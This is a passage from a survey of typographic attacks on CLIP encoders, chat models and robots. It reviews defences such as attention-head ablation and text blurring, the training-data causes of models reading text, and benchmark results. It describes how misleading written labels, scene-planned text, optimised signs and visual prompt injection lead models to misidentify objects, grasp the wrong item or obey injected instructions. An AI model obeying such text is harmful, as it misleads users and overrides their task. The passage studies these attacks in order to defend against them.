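Switching off the heads recovered 17 to 22 points of accuracy and lowered accuracy on clean images by less than one point. The largest losses elsewhere were 1.7 points on aircraft types and 1.2 on food, both in the Large model. Although the team had chosen the heads using printed text, accuracy also rose on photographs of real handwriting, by 12 to 17 points on RTA-100, 15 to 22 on PAINT, and 9 to 31 on the photographs of Materzyńska and colleagues.

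The blurring column shows results after the team ran a text detector on each image and blurred whatever it found. This worked better than switching off heads in all five models. Blurring removes the word but can't restore the parts of the object that the letters covered, so the gap between the two columns is a rough estimate of how much the word still influences the model after the ablation. The gap is under 2 points in the Base model but nearly 11 in G, where much of the word's influence evidently doesn't pass through the ablated heads. As a practical defence, blurring has the drawback that it needs an extra detection step for every image, whereas the ablation is a one-off change to the model.

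Hufe and colleagues also tried the method on WhyLesionCLIP, a model for classifying skin lesions. On one melanoma dataset, adding misleading text cut its accuracy from 84.1% to 62.1%, and switching off the typographic heads brought it back to 81.4%. Probes could pick out written words more easily in a sister model for X-rays. The researchers suggest this is because X-rays often carry printed markers, such as an "R" for the right side.

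### Telling lexical from semantic heads without labels

A head can attend to a patch with letters but copy something else from it, such as the colour of the sign. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) make this objection to attention-based scores in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*. They argue that the scores rank heads noisily and may reflect correlation, so they examine what each head copies instead.

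Liu and colleagues use a sparse transcoder, a small network that re-expresses an attention head's output as a combination of a few features from a large set. In the Base model, a head outputs 64 numbers at each position, and the transcoder has 16 times as many features. Only the 128 strongest features stay active for any input, which pushes each feature towards a single recognisable meaning. Every head has its own encoder, so no feature can mix the output of two heads. A shared decoder then predicts what the whole attention step adds to the model's running sum. They trained transcoders for the last fifth of the layers on unlabelled ImageNet images.

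They scored the features in two ways. The first, the Clarity Score, comes from earlier work and is the average cosine similarity between the CLIP embeddings of the images that activate a feature most. A feature for mallards scores high because its images look alike, while a feature for text scores low because its images (product labels, book covers, engraved plaques) have little in common except writing.

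The second score uses images with a strip of text added along one side. It measures how much a feature's activation would grow if the head paid slightly more attention to position *t*:

$$\frac{\partial b_c}{\partial s_t} = a_t\left(g_t - \sum_k a_k g_k\right)$$

Here $b_c$ is the activation of feature *c*, $s_t$ the raw attention score before the weights are scaled to sum to 1, $a_t$ the resulting weight, and $g_t$ how well the content at position *t* matches the feature. The result is large and positive only if the head attends to the position and the content there matches the feature better than average. The Text Attribution Score is the average of the positive values over the patches with text, divided by the sum of that average and the average for the other patches. Values near 1 mean that the feature depends on text.

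Liu and colleagues averaged both scores over each head's features and called the heads at the text-dependent extreme lexical, as opposed to semantic heads, whose features respond to objects. The two scores agreed in the late layers, although one uses groups of similar images and the other uses attention. The team then set α to 1 in the lexical heads, as in the earlier study. It also tested a gated version that suppresses a head only when it fires unusually strongly. The gate compares the size $\varphi_i(x)$ of the head's contribution to the class token with its mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$ on images without text, and suppresses the head if

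$$\frac{\varphi_i(x) - \mu_i}{\sigma_i} > \theta$$

The next table averages results over five encoders. The last column covers ImageNet pictures to which an image editor added false class names in forms such as neon signs, speech balloons and engraved plates.

| Method | Clean images | RTA-100 | Materzyńska and colleagues | PAINT | Edited images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 81.5% | 55.1% | 45.6% | 55.1% | 57.7% |
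| Hufe and colleagues, rerun | 81.3% | 66.1% | 63.7% | 70.9% | 71.4% |
| Clarity Score | 80.5% | 69.9% | 82.4% | 70.9% | 75.3% |
| Text Attribution Score | 81.1% | 70.8% | 75.8% | 71.6% | 76.7% |
| Clarity Score, gated | 81.4% | 67.7% | 76.8% | 68.4% | 74.8% |
| Text Attribution Score, gated | 81.2% | 69.4% | 73.0% | 70.5% | 76.2% |

The largest single gain was 46.9 points, for the H model on the photographs of Materzyńska and colleagues. The averages don't show that selecting heads by Clarity Score lowered the bigG model's accuracy on clean images by 3.3 points, a loss the gate reduced to 0.4. The advantage over the earlier method also depends on which figures are used for that method. Those that Hufe and colleagues published, using more data, average 68.5% on RTA-100 and 72.2% on PAINT, close to or slightly above the newer results. The term "label-free" applies only to how the Clarity Score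 picks heads, because Liu and colleagues set the gate's threshold θ by its accuracy on attacked images.

Their objection to attention scores is only partly fair. Hufe and colleagues used attention to order the heads for testing, then kept a head only if switching it off improved accuracy. A head that attends to letters but copies nothing harmful would fail that test. A noisy order can still make the search miss useful heads, because it stops after ten failures in a row.

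The transcoder may not be necessary for finding lexical heads. Liu and colleagues switched off heads one at a time to measure how much each mattered, then checked how well various scores predicted the resulting ranking, where a rank correlation of 1 would be perfect. The Text Attribution Score reached 0.57 in the Base model and 0.35 in H. A simpler score that used the same kind of gradient without a transcoder reached 0.65 and 0.40. The Clarity Score did best, at 0.71 and 0.40, but it needed a separate encoder for each head and dropped to 0.49 and 0.12 with one encoder for all heads.

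The same group had already done without a trained transcoder in *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026), which tests random directions in each head's output. If a random direction has probability *p* of isolating the text signal, the number of directions needed to find at least one with probability *P* is

$$K \ge \frac{\log(1-P)}{\log(1-p)}$$

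If *p* is 1%, for example, 459 directions give a 99% chance. The method is practical because each head's output has few dimensions, so there is less unrelated content to obscure the signal.

### What ablation proves about cause

Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, ranks evidence about a model's components from weakest to strongest: correlation, decodability, an intervention effect, a specific causal contribution, and a mechanistic role. Linear probes establish decodability. An ablation that changes the model's answers establishes an intervention effect, but the change might come from general disruption.

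Huang's experiments on the language model GPT-2 show that ablating attention heads can give misleading results. A common way of coding the ablation zeroes part of the attention step's output after the model has mixed the heads together. The resulting estimates of each head's importance had almost no correlation with those from a correct ablation, and the two methods' lists of the five most important heads did not overlap. With the correct method, the top five heads mattered far more than random sets of heads for copying a word sequence, but Huang found no reliable evidence that they mattered more for copying than for arithmetic.

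Both of Huang's checks can be applied to the typographic heads. For each encoder, Liu and colleagues drew 20 random sets of late heads, each the same size as the set chosen by the Clarity Score. On average, suppressing a random set changed accuracy on attacked images by between −5 and +8 points, depending on the encoder, and lowered accuracy on clean images by 4 to 12 points. Suppressing the selected heads raised accuracy on attacked images by 13 to 23 points. This beat the best random set in every encoder, though by only 0.2 points in bigG. Hufe and colleagues provide the evidence for specificity. Their ablation cut the Base model's word reading by 30 points but left its recognition of clean images intact, whereas general disruption would have damaged both.

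Zeroing a head also creates an internal state that did not occur in training, which may cause some of the effect. According to *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026), the choice of replacement value can change which components seem to matter. Shifting attention by degrees is less prone to this problem, because a head could produce values of α between 0 and 1 on its own.

Ablation can also miss heads that matter. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers disabled a layer of attention heads in a language model, a later layer appeared to take over its function. If CLIP's heads compensate for one another in this way, switching one off might not improve accuracy until its backup is off too. The search by Hufe and colleagues never returns to a head it has skipped, so it could overlook such pairs. This may be one reason why blurring the text works better than their ablation.

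### How far reading and seeing separate

The lexical heads appear to respond more to the form of writing than to its meaning. When Liu and colleagues replaced the words in their test images with scrambled letter shapes and ranked the heads again, the new ranking had a rank correlation with the original of 0.98 in the Base model and 0.79 in H. In H, strips without writing worked much less well for identifying the heads that mattered. In the Base model, a blank strip worked almost as well as real text, so some of its "lexical" heads may respond to anything along the edge of the picture.

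Other evidence suggests that CLIP processes letters partly separately from meaning. Materzyńska and colleagues found that the image encoder matches pictures of words with photographs of the scenes they describe, but is also good at matching nonsense words, which it cannot do by meaning. *Language-biased image classification* (2022) compared how CLIP represents 156 images with and without words on them. The words biased CLIP's answers towards themselves, but their effect on the image's representation did not depend on the word's category, as it should have if written words and pictured objects shared a representation. This result is compatible with multimodal neurons such as the Spider-Man neuron if they make up only part of what the encoder computes.

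The separation is incomplete, however. After the ablation by Hufe and colleagues, the bigG model still picked the right word 54.5% of the time. Text can even distort the Clarity Score, which relies on CLIP embeddings. When Liu and colleagues added words from a list of five to the images used for scoring, CLIP produced similar embeddings for pictures with the same word, and text features no longer stood out. The score's correlation with the heads' real importance fell from 0.61 to 0.17 in the Base model and from 0.28 to zero in the H model. Measuring similarity with DINOv2, an encoder trained without language, avoided the problem.

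Both defences also act only on the class token, so chat models that take patch features as input can still receive the word. Liu and colleagues tested such models by silencing the lexical heads at every position in the vision encoder and asking questions about images with misleading text. Accuracy rose by only 1.1 to 2.4 points in Gemma 3 and Qwen3-VL models and barely changed in InternVL3.5. In the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3, silencing a random set of heads worked as well as silencing the lexical heads on the easy and medium questions, and less well only on the hard ones.

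## Why does training on web captions teach a model to read?

Web captions often repeat words that appear in the picture. For example, the caption for a book cover usually includes the title printed on it. Contrastive training rewards anything that helps the model pick the right caption from the batch, and reading the printed words works very well for pairs like this.

### Why reading lowers the loss

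Suppose a batch has six pairs: two book covers, two film posters and two shampoo bottles. Each caption names the kind of object and repeats its printed title or brand, as in "The Jungle Book, paperback". The loss then depends on how many captions the model has to guess between:

| What the model can do | Captions left to guess between | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 | 1.79 |
| Tell books, posters and bottles apart | 2 | 0.69 |
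| Read the titles and brands | 1 | close to 0 |

When a caption repeats the text in its image, a model that can read gets the lowest loss even if it can't tell a book from a bottle. Once it can read, it also learns less from these pairs. A pair changes the model only to the extent that the probability it gives the right caption is below 1, so a model that can read the brand on a shampoo bottle learns little from the photograph about what shampoo bottles look like.

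Real batches contain many such pairs. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *T-MARS*, sorted 500 pairs from the public LAION collection by hand:

| What links the image to its caption | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Visual content, with no text in the image | 46.7% |
| Visual content, with unrelated text in the image | 9.8% |
| Both visual content and text | 19.1% |
| Text only, as on many book covers | 20.7% |
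| Nothing | 3.7% |

At that rate, a batch of 32,768 would include about 6,800 pairs that a model can match only by reading. A model that recognised these images as covers and logos but couldn't read them might have to guess among 6,800 captions, for a loss of about 8.8 on each. Design and colour would narrow the choice in practice, but reading would still help a lot. Larger batches contain more covers that look alike, so they push a model to read, just as they push it to represent the bear as well as the ice.

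### How often captions repeat printed words

Lin, He and colleagues (2023), in *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*, ran text-recognition software on nearly 2 billion images from LAION-2B. It found text in 54.6% of them. In about 61% of the images with text, or a third of all images, the caption repeated at least one word exactly. (The paper's introduction puts the share of such captions at over 90%, which doesn't match these counts.)

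Across all captions, 15% of the words also appeared in the image. The software often misreads letters, and allowing for small differences in spelling raised the share to 30%. Both figures include common words such as "the", which do little to identify a caption.

These captions are common in LAION partly because an earlier CLIP model was used to filter the data. LAION kept only image-caption pairs with a cosine similarity of at least about 0.28, as measured by OpenAI's ViT-B/32. Lin and colleagues took images containing text from the collection, painted over the text and scored them again with the same model. The average similarity fell from 0.336 to 0.297. When they instead painted over the areas where other, randomly chosen images had text, it fell only to 0.326, so most of the drop came from losing the words. Because the filtering model could already read, the training data for later models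 was skewed towards pairs whose captions matched the text in the image.

Conceptual 12M, a dataset assembled with fixed rules and no CLIP model, has fewer such captions. Lin and colleagues found that 37% of its images contain text and that 6% of its caption words exactly repeat that text. The two datasets differ in other ways, but the comparison suggests that the web supplies many of these captions and that selection by CLIP increases their share. OpenAI has not released the original CLIP's training data, so outsiders can't run the same count on it.

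### Training with and without text

To test whether these captions cause the reading, Lin and colleagues trained new models on selected parts of LAION-2B. This table gives their zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet after training on 12 million pairs:

| Training images | ResNet-50 | ViT-B |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 36.0% | 31.4% |
| Only images without text | 40.9% | 37.0% |
| Only images with text | 12.9% | 12.9% |

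The models trained only on images with text were the best at matching a picture of a word to the word itself, and the worst at recognising objects. The captions caused most of the loss in object recognition. In a smaller experiment with 3 million pairs, a ResNet-50 reached 19.3% accuracy when every training image contained text but no caption repeated any of it. It reached 20.4% with a random sample, and 1.2% when the captions consisted entirely of words in the image. Some of the drop to 1.2% may come from shorter captions and a narrower range of images, since the researchers selected existing pairs and did not rewrite captions for the same pictures.

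The team also trained a model on 107 million pairs after discarding every image in which the software found text. It averaged 44.3% over 38 tasks, almost the same as a model trained on an unfiltered pool of 1.28 billion pairs, which averaged 43.7%. But its average cosine similarity between words and pictures of those words was 0.163, against 0.338 for the other model. Cosines from different models aren't strictly comparable, but the difference is large enough to suggest that a model can reach this level of general accuracy with much less ability to read.

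### Whether reading requires captions

Captions seem to help a model learn to read, beyond what it might learn from pictures of text alone. *Data or Language Supervision* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared two encoders trained on the same 10 million images, one with captions, as in CLIP, and one with DINO, which uses images alone. The encoders were about equally good on ImageNet. A chat model built on the caption-trained encoder scored 47.5% on questions that require reading, while one built on the DINO encoder scored 40.0%. The two chat models were close on most other kinds of question.

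The advantage of captions can disappear with a different choice of training images. In *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning*, Fan, Tong and colleagues (2025) ran a similar comparison with 2 billion images. On questions about text and charts, the model with the image-only encoder scored 26.8%, and the one with the caption-trained encoder scored 36.1%. Training the image-only encoder on only the half of the images that contained text raised the score to 33.2%. Training it on only the 1.3% that showed charts, tables or documents raised the score to 40.4%, higher than with the caption-trained encoder.

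An encoder can therefore learn to represent writing without captions if enough of its training images contain text. But both studies measured reading after further training in a chat model, which could itself have learned what the letters meant. Neither tested whether a written word overrides the object in the image. Captions plausibly matter more for that effect, because they train the encoder to place a picture of a taxi and a picture of the word "taxi" near the same sentences.

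### Filtering out pairs that only reading can match

Discarding every image with text would also discard many useful photographs, such as one captioned "vintage wine" that shows a bottle with "vintage" on its label. Maini and colleagues designed T-MARS (Text Masking and Re-Scoring) to keep these. It detects the text in each image and fills those areas with the average colour of the surrounding pixels. It then uses an existing CLIP model to score how well each masked image matches its original caption, and drops the half of the pairs with the lowest scores. Training uses the original, unmasked images from the remaining pairs.

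On the 500 pairs sorted by hand, T-MARS removed 95 of the 103 in which only the text in the image matched the caption. It kept 46 of the 96 in which both the text and the visual content matched, while an older filter that drops any image whose text overlaps with the caption kept 21. T-MARS also removed 76 of the 234 pairs whose images had no text, because CLIP gave them low scores.

The next table shows zero-shot ImageNet accuracy for two starting pools. Within each pool, every model trained on the same number of examples, counting repeats, so models with smaller filtered sets trained on each pair more often.

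| Filter | LAION, 64 million pairs (ResNet-50) | DataComp, 128 million pairs (ViT-B/32) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.3% | 17.6% |
| CLIP score without masking | 25.7% | 27.3% |
| Text overlap with the caption | 29.1% | 29.4% |
| T-MARS | 32.5% | 33.0% |

CLIP-score filtering helped on the DataComp pool, which contained many poorly matched pairs, but slightly hurt on LAION, which had already been filtered this way. T-MARS beat CLIP-score filtering by about 6 points on DataComp and about 7 on LAION.

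A further experiment supports keeping images with both kinds of match. Maini and colleagues added different types of pairs to their own small training set. Pairs in which only the text matched lowered accuracy about as much as mislabelled pairs did. Images with useful visual content raised accuracy by similar amounts whether they carried matching text, unrelated text or none.

These results measure how well models recognise ordinary objects. Maini and colleagues did not test typographic attacks, and training on the images of bottles and boxes that T-MARS keeps still rewards reading. Better accuracy after filtering therefore does not guarantee that a misleading note will have less effect.

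### Training sets compared under attack

Westerhoff and colleagues do provide a test of attacks. The OpenCLIP team trained the ten ViT-B/16 models that scored from 68% to 92% on SCAM's handwritten photographs, each on different data. Eight of the ten come from *DataComp* (2023), a benchmark in which researchers choose pairs from a fixed pool and train on them with a fixed recipe. Seven of those eight processed 1.28 billion examples each:

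| How the pairs were chosen | Pairs | ImageNet | SCAM, handwritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caption contains an ImageNet category | 317 million | 56.1% | 91.8% |
| Image resembles ImageNet images | 293 million | 57.2% | 91.0% |
| Basic rules on language and size | 298 million | 51.6% | 90.1% |
| No filter | 1.28 billion | 45.9% | 88.7% |
| Image resembles ImageNet, and high CLIP score | 140 million | 63.1% | 80.1% |
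| LAION's rules | 130 million | 55.3% | 79.2% |
| High CLIP score | 384 million | 57.8% | 71.2% |

The three models that used a CLIP score to match images with captions are the most vulnerable. Westerhoff and colleagues suggest that the filter passes on the weakness of the model that computes the scores. Their suggestion fits the finding that printed words raise those scores.

Comparing the unfiltered pool with the CLIP-score set isn't enough to establish this. The CLIP-score set is less than a third of the size, and its model is 12 points better on ImageNet, so that model may have learned more of everything, including reading. The models in the first two rows are a better comparison for the CLIP-score model. They had training sets of roughly similar size and nearly the same ImageNet accuracy, but did about 20 points better under attack, so neither dataset size nor general ability can explain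 much of that gap. Each row is a single training run, however, so differences of two or three points mean little.

The remaining three models, trained on two versions of LAION and on a larger DataComp set, scored 68% to 69%. They processed at least ten times as many examples as the other seven, so they are a poor comparison. A model trained on data selected by the combined image and CLIP-score filter scored 80.1% after 1.28 billion examples, but one trained for ten times as long on a larger pool with the same filter scored 68.4%. The overall range of 92% to 68% therefore combines the effects of data selection and longer training.

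The effect of the CLIP-score filter persists in larger models. Among ViT-L/14 models that processed about 13 billion examples, the one trained on the unfiltered pool scored 74.7% on the handwritten photographs, and the one trained on the CLIP-score set scored 57.6%. A third, trained on data filtered by LAION's rules, which also use a CLIP score, scored 74.9%. LAION's rules may have avoided the drop because their scores come from OpenAI's ViT-B/32, which is less easily misled by handwriting than the ViT-L/14 used for the other filter.

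Using CLIP to choose training pairs can't be the only cause, though. MetaCLIP's developers instead chose pairs by matching captions to a list of terms, yet its two ViT-B/16 models did worse than all ten, at 58.7% and 60.8%. Fan and colleagues' software detected text in half of MetaCLIP's images, so ordinary web data can apparently teach a model to rely on text if training lasts long enough.

### Newer filters and rewritten captions

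Recent filters mostly aim at general accuracy. *Understanding the Gain from Data Filtering in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) describes scoring pairs with an existing model as particularly effective, and proves that filtering helps when some captions are randomly mismatched. A caption that repeats the title of a pictured book is a different problem, because it matches its image and gets a high score. *What Does the Caption Really Say?* (2026) notes that many filters reduce each pair to a single score. Its method swaps individual phrases in the caption and uses the result to decide which pairs to keep.

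The usual tests could easily miss a growing reliance on text. *Train a Unified Multimodal Data Quality Classifier with Synthetic Data* (2025) reports that mixing the data it selected with data selected by an earlier filter gave the best average on DataComp's 38 tasks at the 128-million-pair scale. Those tasks don't include typographic attacks, and adding an attack test wouldn't help much because models trained at that scale are among the weak encoders that handwriting barely affects.

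Another option is to replace web captions with descriptions from a captioning model, which could train the model to attend to what the picture shows. There is little evidence for this so far. A large MetaCLIP model trained with rewritten captions scored 66.6% on the handwritten photographs, compared with 62.3% for one of the same size trained on the original captions, but the two may differ in other ways. *SuperCLIP* (2025) reports, however, that CLIP's performance tends to fall as the share of longer, rewritten captions rises, and adds a classification loss to make better use of them.

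### Whether reading is a shortcut

For many image-caption pairs, reading the text in the image is the right way to match it to its caption. If someone searches for a particular book, the title on the cover identifies it better than anything else in the picture. Slogans and brand names are also part of what an image shows. Reading becomes a shortcut when the model treats a word as evidence that the object it names is present. That rule fails when the image shows a clock with a note on it that reads "taxi".

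Removing text from the training data weakens the useful ability along with the harmful one. Lin and colleagues measured this with BLIP, a model that can answer questions and write captions, after pre-training it on 3 million pairs:

| Pre-training images | Questions about ordinary photographs | Questions that require reading |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 71.1% | 15.4% |
| Only images without text | 71.2% | 13.7% |
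| Only images with text | 68.9% | 19.1% |

More text did not always improve reading, either. In the subset where CLIP's scores depended most on text, accuracy on the reading questions was 18.4%, slightly below the result for all images with text, and accuracy on ordinary photographs fell to 64.2%.

A model could in principle read a note saying "taxi" on a clock and still recognise the clock, but typical web captions do little to train it to distinguish a written word from the object it names. The caption "taxi" fits both a photograph of a taxi and a picture of the word. Training would favour the distinction if the same batch contained captions such as "a clock with a note reading taxi" and "a taxi with a clock on the dashboard".

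## Are chat assistants and robots misled by text in images too?

Misleading notes in images fool many chat models, some far more often than others, even though chat models have two advantages over image-text encoders. The user's question specifies what to look for, and the language model could in principle infer that a clock with a note reading "taxi" is still a clock.

### SCAM as a multiple-choice test

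Westerhoff and colleagues showed SCAM's photographs to 12 chat models. They asked which entity the image depicted, gave the object and the written word as options (a) and (b), and told each model to answer with only the letter.

| Chat model | Clean | Handwritten | Computer font |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Llama3 8B | 98.1% | 39.5% | 44.0% |
| LLaVA 1.6 7B | 97.5% | 58.4% | 61.5% |
| LLaVA 1.6 13B | 98.9% | 58.0% | 55.4% |
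| LLaVA 1.6 34B | 99.0% | 84.9% | 85.1% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 97.2% | 58.1% | 64.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 99.1% | 52.0% | 64.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 97.4% | 81.7% | 83.7% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 90B | 98.9% | 71.0% | 74.7% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 99.2% | 88.1% | 87.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 99.4% | 84.7% | 87.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3% | 91.1% | 90.3% |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 96.8% | 94.6% |

Handwriting lowered the scores of the LLaVA and Gemma 3 models with 13 billion parameters or fewer by between 39 and 59 points. GPT-4o's score fell by about 3 points and Claude Sonnet 4's by about 8.

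Typed words are a worse substitute for handwriting with chat models than with encoders. When handwriting misled a chat model, typed words on the same photograph also misled it about 62% of the time on average, compared with 95% for the stronger encoders.

### Weak encoder or small language model

Westerhoff and colleagues blame weak vision encoders and small language models. All four LLaVA models use OpenAI's ViT-L/14 with 336-pixel input, which by itself scored only 33.9% on handwriting. LLaVA 34B reached 84.9% with the same type of encoder, so a better language model can apparently make up for much of the encoder's weakness. The language model's size may not be the reason, because the 34B version uses a model from a different family (Yi) than the 13B version (Vicuna). Gemma 3 12B also did worse than Gemma 3 4B, and the 90B Llama model did worse than LLaVA 34B.

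The team also trained a version of LLaVA 1.5 7B with a CLIPA encoder, keeping the language model, training data and procedure the same. By itself, this encoder had scored 74.8% on the handwritten photographs. The new version of LLaVA scored 45.5% on them, while the original scored 54.7%. The new version was also worse on clean photographs, at 89.7% against 97.2%, so handwriting lowered accuracy by similar amounts, 44 points for the new version and 42 for the original. This was one training run with a small language model and no tuning of the settings, so it doesn't rule out the encoder as a cause. But it shows that an encoder's resistance to written words in zero-shot classification doesn't always carry over to a chat model. One possible reason is that LLaVA uses the encoder's patch features, not its image embedding.

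Cheng, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Typographic Deceptions*, give examples in which CLIP correctly distinguishes the object from the added text. Westerhoff and colleagues cite this work to support the view that the encoder works properly and the fault lies in how chat models connect images to language. A few examples are weak evidence, but later fine-tuning experiments, described below, also suggest this.

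### Misleading text that suits the picture

The words on SCAM's notes are unrelated to the object. A plausible false label, such as the name of a similar car on a photograph of a car, might be more convincing. Qraitem, Tasnim and colleagues tested this in *Vision-LLMs Can Fool Themselves with Self-Generated Typographic Attacks* (2024), using photographs of pets, cars, flowers, aircraft and food. They put the text in white strips above and below each photograph, so that it covered none of the image. In one condition the text was a random wrong class, and in another it was the wrong class closest to the right one by CLIP's similarity scores. In a third, GPT-4V chose a wrong class and wrote a sentence to support it.

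| Chat model | No text | Random class | Similar class | Class with supporting sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 72.7% | 66.0% | 38.9% | 31.8% |
| LLaVA 1.5 | 50.8% | 27.3% | 18.3% | 9.9% |
| InstructBLIP | 60.2% | 26.8% | 20.6% | 14.9% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 27.7% | 25.6% | 25.7% | 22.4% |

The answer options were the same in every condition, so harder choices can't explain the drops. GPT-4V's accuracy fell by only 7 points when the added text named a random class, but by 34 when it named a similar one. MiniGPT-4's accuracy barely changed. Qraitem and colleagues attribute this to its poor reading, but its accuracy was also low to begin with. Relying on the text is somewhat reasonable in this test, since a person who can't tell two aircraft apart would probably believe a printed caption too.

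*SceneTAP* (Cao, Xing and colleagues, 2024) also fits the position and appearance of the text to the scene. A planner based on a language model chooses the words and where to put them, and an image generator draws them into the picture. The researchers then printed some of the planned text and placed it in real scenes, where it misled several chat models.

Newer models do better on SCAM, but text that suits the picture still misleads them. Lu, Yin and Huang (2026), in *QuISE*, tested four models on all three kinds of image. The table shows their accuracy with the misleading text present:

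| Chat model | Unrelated word, handwritten (SCAM) | Text planned for the scene | Plausible wrong class |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 99.1% | 86.8% | 54.8% |
| LLaVA-OneVision 8B | 92.9% | 72.3% | 11.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 89.7% | 71.9% | 17.1% |
| InternVL3.5 8B | 78.7% | 59.3% | 4.5% |

All four models came out before 2026, so these figures may not describe the strongest current assistants. The questions also vary in difficulty between columns even without misleading text, so the gaps between columns don't measure the strength of the attack alone. For a fairer comparison, the team drew 600 attacked images equally from the three sources. Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-OneVision averaged 57.1% on these, and 88.9% on the same images without the misleading text.

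Lu and colleagues then altered the text to find out what made it harmful. Changing its appearance, such as by blurring it, rotating it or using another font, raised the average only to 64.6%. Changing or removing its meaning, such as by replacing "pen" with "object", scrambling the letters or deleting the word, raised the average to 86.6%. In another experiment, text irrelevant to the question did little harm, whether or not it described something in the picture. A wider range of text seems to mislead CLIP, since even random strings lowered its accuracy in the experiment by Materzyńska and colleagues.

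### Knowing when to read

A chat assistant can't ignore all text in images, because people ask it about signs, menus and labels. In *Read or Ignore?*, Waseda, Yamabe and colleagues (2025) introduced RIO-Bench to test whether a model can read text when a question requires it and ignore it otherwise. The 3,166 test photographs all come from a dataset of questions about text in images, and also have object labels. Each photograph has one question that requires reading and one about which of four objects is present.

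The model answers each question twice, once with the original photograph and once after the researchers have added a misleading word without covering existing text. For the object question, the word names one of the wrong options, and for the reading question, it is a plausible wrong answer written by a language model. A model that ignored all writing would do well on the object questions but fail the reading questions.

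| Chat model | Object question | With misleading word | Reading question | With misleading word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 1.5 7B | 93.5% | 73.7% | 49.5% | 45.1% |
| LLaVA 1.5 13B | 92.5% | 68.3% | 54.5% | 49.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 96.9% | 65.9% | 84.6% | 78.1% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 96.1% | 72.4% | 84.0% | 78.9% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | 95.5% | 59.2% | 65.5% | 56.2% |
| SmolVLM 2B | 92.1% | 51.3% | 72.3% | 66.3% |

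The misleading word lowered the models' scores by 20 to 41 points on object questions but only 4 to 9 on reading questions. Reading well did not prevent the larger drop. Qwen2.5-VL read far better than LLaVA 1.5 7B, but its score on object questions fell more. All six models did worse when the word named a closely related object than when it named a very different one. Qwen2.5-VL, for example, scored 58.0% with closely related words and 71.5% with very different ones.

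The word doesn't have to be among the answer options to have an effect. When Waseda and colleagues asked models to name the objects freely, Qwen2.5-VL's score fell from 59.6 to 26.0. (This score is not a plain accuracy, because it rewards answers close to the right name and penalises answers close to the added word.)

Liu and colleagues tested more recent models on the object questions under typographic attack. Three Qwen3-VL models scored 63% to 70%, two InternVL3.5 models 53% to 58%, and two Gemma 3 models 44% to 48%. Larger models weren't reliably better here either. The 14B version of InternVL3.5 scored 5 points lower than the 8B version.

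RIO-Bench also provides better evidence about the cause than the encoder swap does. Waseda and colleagues fine-tuned two chat models on images with misleading words, adjusting either the language model or the vision encoder:

| Part adjusted | LLaVA 1.5 7B, attacked objects | Qwen2.5-VL 7B, attacked objects |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 73.7% | 65.9% |
| Vision encoder only | 83.8% | 62.3% |
| Language model only | 97.8% | 98.5% |

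If adjusting the language model is enough, the unchanged encoder must already supply most of the information needed to recognise the object. The gains probably overstate this, because the added word was always a wrong option and a model could learn to rule it out. In fact, both models with an adjusted language model did slightly better with the misleading word than without it. (The costs of such training belong with the other defences, in the next section.)

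### A robot that picks up the label

In *Not What You Asked For*, Iranmanesh and Liu (2026) studied what happens when a robot acts on a false label. In a simulated home, a robot had to find a named object, pick it up and take it to a given place. The researchers put a sticker with the object's name on a surface that the robot would reach before the object.

Without stickers, the robot completed 10 of the 1,199 tasks and failed another 49 only at the last step, putting the object down. Iranmanesh and Liu used these 59 tasks so that they could attribute a wrong choice to the sticker. With the stickers added, the robot picked up the wrong thing in 40 of the 59 tasks (67.8%). It took the sticker in 37 of them and a knife standing in front of a partly hidden sticker in the other three.

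The robot's CLIP classifier failed. A separate detector outlined the objects in view, and CLIP compared each cropped image with the name of the goal. If the best match had a cosine similarity above 0.28, the robot recorded that object as the goal in its three-dimensional map of the home. Real goal objects scored between 0.28 and 0.30, so raising the threshold much would have made the robot miss them. The robot then went to the recorded position, sometimes after exploring elsewhere for several seconds, and grasped whatever was there without checking again. In the 19 tasks where the attack failed, the robot never saw the sticker clearly enough for it to score above the threshold.

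The 67.8% is not an estimate for household robots in general, because Iranmanesh and Liu added the CLIP classifier themselves. They state that written words do not fool the detector that the standard version of this robot uses. They argue that their design resembles other robots that use CLIP or SigLIP, and report that they also misled EmbCLIP, another group's navigation system, but they give no success rate for it. Any robot that, like this one, stores a label and never verifies it can act on a single misreading long after the sticker is out of view.

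In *CHAI* (2026), Burbano and colleagues used written signs to influence chat models controlling drones and ground vehicles. The attacks succeeded more than 87% of the time in real-world tests with robotic vehicles. The researchers optimised both the wording and the appearance of the signs, so this rate isn't comparable with that of a plain sticker.

### Text as an instruction

A note reading "taxi" gives a model false evidence about an object, but the model still tries to answer the user's question. Text in an image can also act as an instruction and change what the model tries to do, which researchers call visual prompt injection. Lu and colleagues cite work in which such text replaced the user's task with another one, or led a model to comply with harmful requests despite its safety training. Tests such as SCAM and RIO-Bench don't measure this, and a model that correctly identifies a clock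 with a false label might still obey a written command. Reading ability may also relate differently to the two attacks. The largest LLaVA model was better than the smaller ones at both reading and resisting false labels, but Kimura and colleagues (2024), cited by Westerhoff and colleagues, found that models with better reading were more susceptible to injected instructions.

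## Which defences against misleading text work, and what do they cost?

A defence against typographic attacks can change the label sentences, the image embedding, the model's weights, some of its attention heads, or the picture. Most defences recover a good part of the accuracy lost to misleading text, and several lower accuracy on ordinary photographs by less than one point. Losing the ability to read is a larger drawback, because a model that ignores writing can't use signs, product labels or documents. Several of the teams that proposed defences didn't measure this loss.

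### Changing the label sentences

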